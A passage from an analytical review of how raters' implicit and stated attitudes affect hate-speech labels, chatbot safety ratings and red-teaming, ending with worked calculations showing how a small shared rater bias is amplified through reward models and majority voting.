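A point means something different on the IAT and competence scales, so the IAT effect is not three times as large as the competence effect. IAT scores in this study ran from −1.5 to 1.5, so one point is a third of the range. On the race test, a point is about two and a half standard deviations. A difference of one standard deviation would be associated with about 4% more hate labels, or 3.1 posts labeled as hate instead of 3. If half the variance in IAT scores is random error, the effect of a rater's lasting association could be about twice as large.

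The write-up has other errors. The formula for a participant's disagreement with others counts agreements instead. This is presumably a misprint, but if the researchers computed it that way, their finding that people disagree more about groups they consider less competent would be reversed. They also report that the odds of disagreement rise by 25% for each point of competence lost, but their coefficient of −0.29 implies a rise of 34%. The 25% figure is the fall in odds for each point gained. These errors don't affect the basic IAT coefficient, but they are a reason to check the analysis.

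*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, the revised version published in a journal in 2023, has the same questionnaire results but omits the IAT analysis. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues now caution that these results "do not directly explain the effects of implicit biases" on hate-speech labels, since people's stated stereotypes may differ from their implicit ones. The team may have dropped the IAT analysis because reviewers objected, because they had doubts about it themselves, or because they needed the space. The most direct evidence for the third premise therefore appears only in a short passage of the preprint's supplement.

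### Why the two results might run in opposite directions

The study found that raters with higher IAT scores marked more posts as hateful. A developer who assumed that the IAT measures the same attitudes as the questionnaire, only more accurately, would expect them to mark fewer.

The two measures may have captured different things. The questionnaire result concerns intelligence, whereas the supplement describes the IAT as measuring a preference for one group over another. People can think a group is capable without liking it, as in the common American stereotype of rich people as competent but cold. Ratings of warmth, which is closer to liking, had no significant relation to the labels. Participants also rated immigrants in general on the questionnaire but compared Mexicans with Americans on the IAT. Someone who detests communism as a system might struggle to pair it with pleasant words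 on the IAT and still think it hateful to call for driving communists from the world, as one of the posts does.

The study design alone could also produce the conflict. Each participant rated all eight groups but took only one IAT. The questionnaire analysis could therefore compare a person's labels for a group she respects with her labels for a group she doesn't, which accounts for some people calling almost everything hateful. The IAT analysis had to compare different people, so anything that raises both IAT scores and a person's general readiness to mark posts would look like an effect of bias. Age might do this, since participants were between 18 and 70, and older people may be slower to switch between the IAT's rules and more likely to object to crude language.

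Differences between the groups could have a similar effect. Suppose people average 0.6 on the communism test and −0.1 on the test about women, and mark four of the seven posts about communists as hateful but only three of those about women. Even if scores made no difference among people who took the same test, hate labels would rise with IAT scores when the two tests were pooled. If scores on each test have a standard deviation of 0.4, the coefficient would be about 0.18, twice the coefficient in the supplement. A model that gives each group its own baseline avoids the problem. The team's model did include the social group in some form, but the description is too short to tell whether it removed these differences.

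The posts suggest another explanation, because some mention a group without attacking it. One accuses a journalist of anti-white hatred. Another reports that unknown people shouting "Allahu Akbar" threw stones at a church in Berlin. A rater who associates Muslims with violence might label that report hateful because of the attack it describes, and the researchers would count this as a hate label on a post about Muslims. Automated filters make a similar error when they mark "I am gay" as hate speech because the word "gay" often appears in abuse. But other posts are vicious, including one that compares Muslims to a virus, and a rater who labels those hateful is following the definition. The supplement gives only the overall relationship, so the extra labels could be mistakes, correct decisions or both.

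Raters might also overcorrect. The participants had just rated eight groups on friendliness and intelligence, so many could have guessed that the study was about prejudice. Someone who noticed her own negative reaction to a group might lean towards marking any doubtful post about it. The trainee doctors who guessed the purpose of Green's study seem to have overcorrected in a similar way. If raters did this, the relationship should be strongest among people who had high IAT scores but rated the group favourably on the questionnaire. The team had both scores for each person, but the supplement doesn't report this comparison.

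A high race IAT score may reflect sympathy for Black people. Allidina, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupling the Conflicting Evaluative Meanings in Automatically Activated Race-Based Associations*, gave the race IAT to two samples of Americans (265 and 626 people), along with a second test that paired Black and White faces with words such as "mistreated" and "privileged". Mistreatment is unpleasant, so a person who thinks of Black people as mistreated may find it easy to pair Black faces with unpleasant words. People who associated Black people more strongly with mistreatment tended to have higher race IAT scores but to express less prejudice on questionnaires. When the researchers controlled for this association, race IAT scores and questionnaires agreed better. A rater with this association would appear biased on the IAT, say positive things about Black people, and have good reason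 to notice posts that attack them. That would explain both results on hate labels. The explanation works less well for communists and liberals, since few Americans think of either as oppressed.

The design flaws are the simplest explanation, and the supplement doesn't rule them out. Overcorrection and sympathy would be worth pursuing if, among participants who passed the checks, those with higher scores marked more posts within each of the eight groups. The existing data could show whether they did.

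### Other studies that come close

Recent studies have given people an implicit bias test along with a task similar to rating, but none found so far relates individual raters' test scores to their safety or preference labels.

In *Giving Robots a Voice* (2024), people described robots' appearance and voices using their own tags and numerical ratings. They tended to call female robots playful and friendly, and male ones assertive and functional. Participants in a second round first read a fact sheet about implicit bias and took an IAT. This training did not significantly reduce measured bias, and the labels hardly changed. Because the bias stayed about the same, the similar labels don't show whether bias affects labeling. The discussion compares the two rounds, but not people with high and low IAT scores.

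Researchers have also built an IAT for a language variety, and a developer would need roughly this kind of test to study attitudes to African American Language (AAL). *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) used words from Straattaal, a Dutch street language, and their Standard Dutch equivalents. A high score means that a person associates Straattaal with people from a migration background. The test therefore measures a stereotype about speakers, and someone can know who speaks a dialect without disliking it. The study did not examine labelling.

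*From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* (2025) used an IAT about gender and careers in an evaluation of automatically generated messages that counter stereotypes. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) applied the idea of measuring associations to language models rather than people, to study why AI moderators wrongly flag harmless text. *Measuring Social Biases of Crowd Workers using Counterfactual Queries* (2020) proposes looking for bias in the labels themselves, on the grounds that people answer surveys in ways that make them look good and that researchers have questioned the IAT. Those doubts may partly explain why so few annotation researchers have used it.

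### Racist beliefs and ratings of two kinds of post

Questionnaire studies can show how closely raters' reported attitudes relate to their labels, but not whether an association a rater doesn't report changes her labels. The strongest results come from *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021). In its first study, 641 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, each rated the same 15 posts: five anti-Black posts, five harmless posts in AAL, and five that contained swearing but no reference to race. In the second study, which is closer to how developers collect labels, 173 workers rated selections from 571 posts, with six raters for each post.

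The workers rated how offensive and how racist they found each post. The researchers defined neither word because they wanted to record the workers' perceptions. The workers also answered questions from the Modern Racism Scale, such as whether discrimination against Black people has ended. The table shows how scores on this scale related to the ratings. A negative figure means that workers with more racist beliefs gave lower ratings.

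| Posts | Raters | Rating of how offensive | Rating of how racist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black | 641 | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| AAL | 641 | No significant link | 0.09 |
| Anti-Black | 173 | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| AAL | 173 | 0.13 (borderline) | No significant link |

The sizes of the figures are not comparable across the two studies. The figures for the 641 raters are correlations, while those for the 173 raters are coefficients from a model that allows for differences between individuals. The study of 173 raters also used only one question from each attitude scale.

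A correlation of −0.57 is very large for this kind of research, and means that racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in ratings of how racist the anti-Black posts were. However, the questionnaire and the posts deal with many of the same issues. One post reads, "Where is white history month?" A person who thinks that discrimination has ended may consider this a fair question, and would then be giving the same opinion in both the questionnaire and her rating. Such raters could badly distort a dataset by letting anti-Black posts through, but the questionnaire is enough to detect their attitude.

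The evidence about AAL is much weaker, although Sap and colleagues present the two findings side by side in their summary. The correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation and applied only to ratings of racism. In the second study, the only sign of a link was with offensiveness. It is odd that anyone would call these posts racist, since in one of them the writer jokes about buying flowers with their last three dollars. The researchers suggest that some people infer from the dialect that the speaker is Black and consider any reference to race racist.

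Politics predicted ratings of AAL more clearly than racist beliefs did. In the second study, conservative raters found the AAL posts both more offensive (0.14) and more racist (0.21), and raters with more traditional values also found them more offensive (0.14). But the AAL posts in that study could contain swearing, and in the first study, traditional raters were more offended by swearing in posts that had nothing to do with race or dialect (a correlation of 0.25). A dislike of swearing could therefore explain part of the result for AAL.

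Black and White raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAL posts, but both groups could still share a bias against the dialect. Detecting such a bias would require changing the post or what raters know about it, as an earlier experiment did by drawing raters' attention to dialect. Comparing raters by demographic group can also hide differences that depend on whom a post targets. In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024), raters' sensitivity to hate depended on the combination of their own group and the group the post was about.

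### Sexist attitudes and tweets about women

Raters with more racist beliefs flagged fewer anti-Black posts, but raters who scored higher on one kind of sexism flagged more abuse of women. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) had 109 American workers on Mechanical Turk label tweets sent to public figures. The researchers considered 50 of the 140 tweets to be sexist or misogynistic hate speech. Each worker marked 15 tweets as hateful or not, then sorted 15 others into five types of hate speech or "not hate speech". Workers averaged about 15 seconds per tweet. Afterwards they filled in questionnaires, including the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory.

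Workers' benevolent sexism, the belief that women need men's protection, had a correlation of 0.48 with the share of tweets they marked as hateful and −0.47 with accuracy, meaning agreement with the researchers' own labels. Hostile sexism was only weakly related to either, at 0.13 and −0.17. With 109 people, the margin of error around 0.48 runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.6, and the one around 0.13 includes zero. A developer who asked only about hostility to women would have missed the kind of sexism that was more closely related to the labels.

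Workers high in benevolent sexism were less accurate and marked more tweets as hateful. In the first round, workers called 28% of the acceptable tweets hateful and missed about half of the hateful ones. A worker who thinks women need protecting may count rudeness to a woman as hate speech. That is an error under the researchers' guidelines, but the worker could also have a broader idea of what counts as hate and would probably defend the label if asked.

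Carelessness could also explain part of the correlation. A worker who clicks at random would mark half the tweets as hateful in the first round but five-sixths in the second, because five of the six options are types of hate speech. If careless workers also give middling answers to statements that most attentive workers reject, they will appear more sexist. The link between benevolent sexism and hate labels did grow, from 0.34 in the first round to 0.50 in the second. Less conscientious workers also marked more tweets as hateful, and that link grew between rounds too. But the researchers excluded nine people who failed attention checks, and careless answers should also have raised scores for hostile sexism, which hardly predicted the labels.

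The researchers also interviewed nine other workers while they labelled tweets. Most put the instructions ahead of their own views, mainly because clients can refuse to pay for work they don't like. One said he would use a definition if the task gave one, and otherwise go by his own idea of hate speech. Another, who had long experience of the platform, considered his own judgement part of what clients were paying for. These workers know they have opinions about hate speech and decide how much to rely on them. Their accounts also suggest that attitudes have more influence when guidelines are vague. We can't test this by comparing the questionnaire studies, because they used different posts and asked about different attitudes.

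Raters' stated attitudes therefore predict their labels, sometimes strongly, when the attitude and the posts concern the same subject. The relationship may not be causal, because none of these studies changed raters' attitudes to see whether their labels changed too. For associations that raters don't report, the evidence for the third premise is one small positive result, which could be a product of the study's design.

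### How much unstable labels can hide

A weak correlation might also mean that the labels are too inconsistent for anything to predict them well. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) tested how consistently raters label the same texts. German speakers fluent in English labelled 96 texts as hateful or not, then labelled them again at least two weeks later. The analysis included the 22 people who completed both rounds and passed every attention check.

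On average, these raters gave a text the same label in both rounds 74.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Half of the texts switched between English and German in the second round, but this didn't cause the inconsistency, because raters were slightly less consistent on texts that stayed in the same language. Individual raters' consistency ranged from 20% to 92%. Tossing a coin would produce about 50%, so hesitation alone can't explain the rater at 20%, who may have misread the options.

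Unreliable labels lower a correlation just as an unreliable IAT does. Suppose a developer tests whether raters' IAT scores predict how they label one post. The IAT has a retest reliability of about 0.5, and a kappa of 0.49 can serve as a rough estimate of the reliability of a single label. Even if raters' lasting associations completely determined their lasting judgements, the developer could expect a correlation of at most about √(0.5 × 0.49), or 0.49. A true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.1.

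Using more posts for each rater helps because some of the changes cancel out, but the study with the IAT had only seven posts for each group. If one label in four changes, equally often in each direction, a rater's count for those seven posts will typically move by about one post from one occasion to the next. A difference of one standard deviation on the IAT went with a difference of about a tenth of a post in that count. A study with hundreds of raters can detect a difference that small, but nobody could see it in one rater's work.

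Unstable ratings can't explain every weak result, however. The correlation of −0.57 between racist beliefs and ratings of anti-Black posts came from an average of only five posts per person, so ratings of at least some posts are stable enough to show a strong relationship. The tiny correlation for AAL came from the same people and the same number of posts. Perhaps nearly everyone rated the AAL posts as harmless, leaving little variation to predict, or racist beliefs have little to do with how people rate AAL.

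Combining raters' labels makes them more stable but does not remove a bias the raters share. Abercrombie and colleagues found that the majority label for each text stayed the same 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. Disagreement between raters does not by itself show bias. In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, some groups of raters disagreed a great deal about labels without over- or under-labelling hate overall.

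Small studies can also miss weak correlations. A developer needs about 780 raters to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1. With 109 raters, the number in the study of sexist attitudes, the developer would miss it about four times in five.

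## Safety raters, evaluators and red-teamers

The raters in the attitude studies labelled posts that people had written. Developers also ask raters whether an AI system's answers are safe, and unconscious bias can affect those verdicts only if the third premise holds there too. Researchers know a good deal about which groups of raters judge chatbots differently, but much less about why.

### 350 conversations and 123 raters

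Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked 123 Americans to judge the same 350 conversations, in which a person had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Each rater answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, which covered serious harm, hatred, false information, political bias and endorsements of people or products. If a rater answered yes to any question, the researchers recorded that rater as judging the reply unsafe.

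They also recorded each rater's gender, ethnicity and age group. They removed 19 people for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 marked just over 60% of the replies safe and 33% unsafe, and were unsure about the rest.

Google's in-house safety experts also judged the conversations, and they disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. In 30% of all conversations, the experts called unsafe what the majority had passed, and in 4% they passed what the majority had called unsafe. These experts write the guidelines for raters, so they may have applied rules that the raters didn't know, or they may simply be stricter than the public.

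Because a single yes makes a reply unsafe, small error rates also add up. A rater who wrongly answered yes to 2% of questions at random would mark about 28% of safe replies as unsafe over 16 questions (1 − 0.98¹⁶).

### Whether members of a group agree with each other

If Black raters and White raters give different verdicts, the difference could come from their backgrounds or from chance. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, developed a method for separating the two and applied it to the 104 raters. It starts from Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement:

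alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The researchers calculate it for pairs of raters within a group, then calculate a matching figure for pairs with one member inside the group and one outside. The group association index is the ratio of the two:

index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

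An index of 1 means that members of a group agree with each other no more than they agree with outsiders. A small group might agree unusually well by chance, so the researchers also run a permutation test. They randomly shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters, leave the ratings unchanged, and recalculate the index. Repeating this many times shows how often a random group scores as high as the real one.

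Neither age nor gender had a significant effect by itself. The effects appeared mainly when the researchers combined gender with ethnicity.

| Group | Raters | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
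| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

White men agreed with each other because they were lenient, marking replies safe nearly three times as often as unsafe, compared with about twice as often for all raters. Asian women agreed more with raters outside their group than with each other, so a developer who recruited one Asian woman to represent the rest would learn little about what the others think.

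These groups are tiny, and only the index for White men remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing many groups. The age result also needs caution, because the raters' ages differ between the two papers. Aroyo and colleagues count 49 members of Generation Z among the 104 raters, whereas the table in *GRASP* lists 34.

Agreement was also low both within and between groups. Two randomly chosen White men agreed only slightly more than a White man and a rater from another group, so gender and ethnicity are poor predictors of how a rater will judge a particular reply.

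Prabhakaran and colleagues also analysed how 4,309 people in 21 countries rated the offensiveness of social media comments. In six of the eight regions, raters agreed significantly more within their own region, with the highest index in sub-Saharan Africa (1.36). The exceptions were the regions centred on India and China. A company that moves its labelling from one continent to another may therefore get different labels even if it keeps the same guidelines.

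### African American and LGBTQ rater pools

A developer might expect people to be better at recognising abuse of their own group than others are. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) compared three pools of young American raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five raters from each pool judged each of 25,500 comments from news sites. The comments came from people rather than an AI system, but the raters applied the kind of harm categories that safety policies use.

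The differences were small. The LGBTQ pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were about 5% higher than the control pool's, and the African American pool's odds did not differ significantly from the control pool's. African American raters were stricter about threats, with about 40% higher odds of seeing one, but slightly more lenient about insults.

The differences are clearer in individual comments than in the averages. One commenter remarked that a news story had left out that a killer was Black and his victims White. All five African American raters called this comment toxic, and none of the control raters did. Another commenter said sarcastically that a man wasn't "brown enough" for people to call him a terrorist. All five control raters called that comment toxic, perhaps because they took the sarcasm literally, but none of the African American raters did.

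Goyal and colleagues picked these examples from the hundred comments with the largest differences, so the examples are far from typical. The average ratings from the African American and control pools differed by at least one point, on a four-point scale, for 12.4% of comments. Some of these differences are bound to be due to chance, since each average came from only five people. Comparing two control pools would have shown how many, but the study had only one.

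The researchers recommend using such pools for comments that mention an identity, because 71% of the comments with large differences mentioned one, compared with about 50% of those with no difference. However, they had chosen two-thirds of all the comments for mentioning one of the two groups, so 71% is only slightly higher than the share expected in a random sample of their comments.

### What a difference between groups can show

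Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the police stop Black drivers unfairly, and it replies that opinions differ. One rater has been stopped many times and marks the reply as misinformation, because he thinks it plays down something he knows to be true. Another marks it unsafe because he thinks chatbots should stay out of politics. A third passes it because she reads the rule on politics as covering only support for a party. A fourth passes it because complaints from Black drivers strike him as exaggerated, although he would deny thinking so.

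Only the fourth rater has anything like an unconscious bias. The others rely on experience, values or a reading of the policy, and each could explain their verdict if asked. If Black raters are more likely to have been stopped, the ratings will differ by race even if nobody in the pool has such a bias.

If every group in the pool has absorbed the same association, as Black and White raters may have done with AAL in Sap's research, the group association index will stay close to 1 despite the bias. A difference between groups is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for unconscious bias.

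Giving the 104 raters IATs would probably not have answered the question, because the pool is too small to detect the weak correlations that the test usually shows.

### Disagreement as information

Aroyo and colleagues avoid the word "bias" and describe differences between raters as diversity. They have good reason to, because a chatbot has millions of users. If a third of them would find a reply harmful and the rest wouldn't, the developer still ought to know.

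A majority vote discards this information. Suppose 20 of the 23 Black raters mark a reply unsafe, and so do 15 of the other 81 raters. Only 35 of the 104 have objected, so the reply is labelled "safe", and the label doesn't show that almost all the Black raters disagreed. If a developer collected just three ratings, the label would also depend on which raters were chosen. With three raters drawn at random from this pool, there would be about a 26% chance that at least two marked the reply unsafe, which would reverse the label.

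Defenders of this view can also point out that calling minority raters biased assumes the majority is right. In Goyal's example of the news story about the killer, the control raters may have been the ones who missed something.

But raters also make mistakes, and a mistake shouldn't count as a perspective just because the rater belongs to a minority. *DICES* removed 15% of its raters for poor work, and no doubt some careless ones remained. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet separate sincere differences of belief from rater error, badly designed tasks and unclear items. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in separating good disagreement from bad. Their permutation test can show that a pattern is unlikely to be random, but not whether a group shares a belief or a misunderstanding.

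If developers store every rater's label instead of only the majority's, they keep the information about disagreements and don't have to decide in advance which ones are sincere. They still have to decide eventually, because a filter must either block a reply or let it through.

### Preferences formed on the spot

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that raters often have no opinion to record, although both sides of that debate assume they do. It draws on research going back to the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave unrelated answers to the same political question from one survey to the next. People dislike admitting that they have no view, so they make one up from whatever the question brings to mind.

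The researchers also looked for inconsistency in two datasets in which people had scored AI answers or judged how harmful prompts were. They found pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale. In one dataset, 20% of the pairs were inconsistent, and in the other, 36%. One rater scored a chatbot's friendly greeting in reply to "Hello" on three occasions, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave the maximum harm score to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and zero to nearly the same request in different words.

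They also examined 44 cases in which the same rater had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange. They attributed 25 to the rater having no opinion and 14 to an opinion formed on the spot, for example about whether a neutral answer was balanced or evasive. The rest were mostly mistakes in doing the task. The researchers based these categories partly on the content of the exchange, assuming that nobody has real preferences about a routine greeting, so the proportions are not independent evidence of what the raters were thinking.

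When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the least consistent raters from the harm dataset, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that much, although Ghafouri and colleagues describe the full 13.2 points in their abstract as the effect of filtering.

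The stricter raters were not necessarily better. A rater who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 will look very consistent because her scores have little room to vary. Filtering for consistency could therefore select people who find nearly everything harmful.

Odd labels may reflect unstable preferences rather than unconscious bias. The same person's rating changed by 100 points between the two reactor prompts, even though nothing about a social group had changed. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits also explained almost none of the inconsistency, so it can't be attributed to a few identifiable bad raters.

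The two explanations can work together, though. A rater without a settled view of what counts as a threat is more likely to form her opinion from whatever stands out, which might be a name or a dialect. Her ratings would then be unstable in general but would lean in one direction whenever the text mentioned a particular group, a pattern that random instability alone would not produce.

Some raters are consistent but don't measure what the developer intended. One may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean supportive, and each may apply that meaning consistently for months. Asking them to rate the same items again would not reveal the problem.

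### Attitudes to AI

Raters may have feelings about AI itself, and these could affect their ratings of every item, including recipes and code that give no clue about anyone's race or gender.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and had to say whether that figure was correct. The researchers had chosen these figures themselves so that they could control the errors. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation.

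Workers who liked AI were less accurate than those who were sceptical of it and let more wrong figures through, even though the task had right answers and no obvious connection with anyone's values. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. A bonus for the best workers made no difference, and neither did the accuracy of the first three suggestions.

The sceptics' advantage may depend on how often the AI is wrong. They rejected more correct suggestions as well as more incorrect ones, and four of the seven tables that counted towards the results contained errors. If sceptics caught an extra 10% of wrong answers but also rejected an extra 5% of right ones, their accuracy would be about 3.6 percentage points higher than other people's with errors in four tables out of seven, but 3.5 points lower if only one answer in ten were wrong. When a person checks an AI model's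 safety verdicts, a sceptical evaluator helps if the model makes many mistakes, but could cause more errors than she prevents if it makes few.

Workers also rejected fewer suggestions when each rejection required the extra effort of supplying the correct figure. Similarly, an evaluator who has to justify every "unsafe" rating in writing might rate more answers safe, whatever she thinks about AI or the people in the text.

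Beck and colleagues measured attitudes with a questionnaire, so the effect they found was of attitudes workers were willing to state. Some evidence suggests that people's implicit attitudes to AI differ from their stated ones. In *Dissociation Between Users’ Explicit and Implicit Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 829 people answered questions about AI and took an IAT. Most expressed a positive attitude, but their IAT responses seemed negative. Women were more negative than men on both measures, and people who worked in AI tended to be positive.

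This gap in average levels does not show that people secretly dislike AI. If the test compared AI with humans, someone who likes AI very much could still appear negative because they like people more. *A cross-cultural comparison on implicit and explicit attitudes toward artificial agents* (2026) also combines an IAT with a questionnaire, in Japanese and Dutch samples, but it concerns robots and avatars, whose appearance may affect attitudes more than anything they write.

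Paid raters may also differ from the public because they see AI make mistakes all day. Beck and colleagues cite a 2023 article on implicit associations by Ofir Turel and Shivam Kalhan as evidence that distrust of algorithms can fade with experience. They also cite research in which people became more distrustful after seeing an algorithm make an error. Either effect could change a rater's labels over a few months on the job, and a test taken at hiring would not detect the change.

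### Distress

Some safety raters spend their shifts reading about violence and sexual abuse, as the Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI did. Distress might change their labels. A numb rater might fail to flag an insult that would have bothered her in her first week, while a shaken one might prefer the answer that sounds most soothing. People working through the same queue could all shift in the same direction, creating a shared bias.

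This is still a hypothesis without data. It would also be a different problem from unconscious bias against a social group, unless distress made raters rely more on their associations. However, a rater might be unaware that her mood was affecting her work, and an IAT about race would not detect that effect.

### Who the red-teamers are

Red-teamers write the attacks that raters later judge, so the red-teamers' own associations could affect an evaluation before any rater sees it. Developers publish little about red-teamers. Aroyo and colleagues report that the people who wrote the conversations in their dataset were told to provoke the chatbot, but they don't report who those people were.

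*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), by Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, describes 38,961 attacks by 324 American crowdworkers. About 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so the dataset mostly reflects what a few dozen people thought of trying. OpenAI used more than 50 experts to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that these experts tended to have advanced degrees or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that their backgrounds had probably influenced which risks they looked for. The expert panels that tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 for help with biological and chemical weapons had a much narrower task, so associations about social groups had less opportunity to affect their work.

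None of these documents reports giving red-teamers an implicit measure, so any effect of associations on their work has to be inferred from what the job involves.

The greatest risk is probably in how red-teamers choose which harms to test for. A red-teamer who regards AAL as careless English may never think to check whether a chatbot gives tenants worse legal advice when they write in AAL. The problem can then go unnoticed without anyone making a biased judgement. In the *DICES* sample, nearly 22% of conversations dealt with race and 10% with gender, so red-teamers do think about social groups, but these figures don't show which harms to those groups they overlooked.

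A larger red team is more likely to find harms that few people would think of, because a harm can get tested if just one member thinks of it. In labelling, a rater who notices something that four colleagues miss can be outvoted. If one person in 50 would think of a particular harm, a team of 20 has a 33% chance of including such a person, and a team of 100 has an 87% chance. These figures assume that the developer recruits from a population that includes such people. If everyone on the team comes from the same few universities, the chance may be close to zero however large the team is.

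Unconscious associations could also affect which groups appear in the prompts. Someone testing whether a chatbot will help with a bombing might make the imaginary bomber a Muslim without thinking, and someone testing for help with fraud might choose a Nigerian. The developer would then learn how the model responds to those characters, but not whether it is more likely to comply when the same request comes from a character of another group. If the developer trains the model to refuse such prompts, it might also learn to treat Muslim or Nigerian names as warning signs. A red-teamer who deliberately chooses a Muslim character to test whether the model stereotypes him would write a very similar prompt, so researchers can't identify an unconscious association from the prompts alone.

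Red-teamers also have to decide what counts as a success. The workers in Anthropic's 2022 project chose the more harmful of two replies at each turn and rated their own success at the end. If a chatbot advises a woman to let her husband handle the mortgage, a red-teamer who thinks women need looking after may see a considerate answer and move on to another topic. Reviewers who read the transcript later can't recover the follow-up questions the red-teamer would have asked after noticing the problem. Judgements of success also vary for reasons unrelated to prejudice. Every conversation in the *DICES* sample came from someone trying to provoke an unsafe answer, yet experts rated more than 40% of the conversations as benign, mostly as banter.

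## How a bias in labels reaches the reward signal

The fourth premise is that a bias in raters' labels carries over into reward signals and safety verdicts. Training could reduce a small bias, leave it unchanged or enlarge it, and the standard formulas for turning labels into rewards let us work out which. It is harder to tell whether a bias in a real model came from its raters, because the model could have picked it up elsewhere.

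### From labels to a reward gap

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score, r, and the chance that a rater chooses answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. If raters choose A in a share p of comparisons, the gap that fits best is:

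r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose the two answers to the tenant in the landlord example give the same advice, but one is in White Mainstream English and the other is in AAL, and each rater picks the mainstream answer with probability 0.55. The reward model then learns a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, in favour of mainstream English.

A bias this slight is very hard to detect in one person's work. Even a rater with no preference has nearly a one in five chance of picking the mainstream answer at least 55 times in 100 such pairs. But with 10,000 such labels, the margin of error is only one percentage point, so a reward model has plenty of data to learn the bias from.

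### From the gap to a new model

The developer now trains the main model to write answers that score well. A model trained on reward alone may drift into odd text that happens to get high scores, so the developer also penalises it for moving away from the starting model. Training maximises:

average reward − λ × distance from the starting model

Here λ is the penalty weight. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the solution, which they write with the inverse of λ:

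new probability of an answer = starting probability × e^(reward / λ) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers to a request add up to 1. It cancels out when one compares two answers:

new odds of A over B = starting odds × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / λ)

With a penalty weight of 0.1, a common choice, the gap of 0.20 becomes 2.0 in the exponent, and e^2.0 is about 7.4. A model that began by giving each answer half the time now gives the mainstream answer about 7.4 times as often as the other, or about 88% of the time.

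The raters' lean of 5 percentage points towards the mainstream answer became a lean of 38 points in the model. It grew because the reward model converts how often raters prefer an answer into a score for how much better it is, and training then makes the model strongly favour the higher-scoring answer. The penalty weight controls how much the lean grows. With a weight of 1, the model would give the mainstream answer 55% of the time, as often as the raters preferred it. Direct preference optimization aims for the same solution, so the same calculation applies.

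The table repeats the calculation for other pools of raters, with the same starting model and a penalty weight of 0.1.

| Source of the labels | Labels favouring the mainstream answer | Reward gap | Mainstream answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater picks it with probability 0.55 | 55% | 0.20 | 88% |
| One rater in ten always picks it, and the rest have no preference | 55% | 0.20 | 88% |
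| 70% of raters pick it with probability 0.55, and 30% with probability 0.45 | 52% | 0.08 | 69% |
| Half the raters lean each way | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Half the labels come from slightly biased raters, and half from an AI judge with no preference | 52.5% | 0.10 | 73% |
| Every rater picks it with probability 0.55, and the developer keeps the majority choice of five | 59% | 0.38 | 98% |

The reward depends on the raters' average bias. If half the raters lean one way and half lean equally far the other way, their biases cancel and the reward model learns no preference, even though every rater is biased. A strong bias in a tenth of the pool can therefore have the same effect as a slight bias in everyone, although only the strong bias might be easy to trace to particular people.

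### What majority voting does

Taking the majority label from several raters reduces random error, but it amplifies a bias they share toward one of two equally good answers. A single rater picks the mainstream answer 55% of the time, a majority of five picks it 59% of the time, and the trained model gives it 98% of the time.

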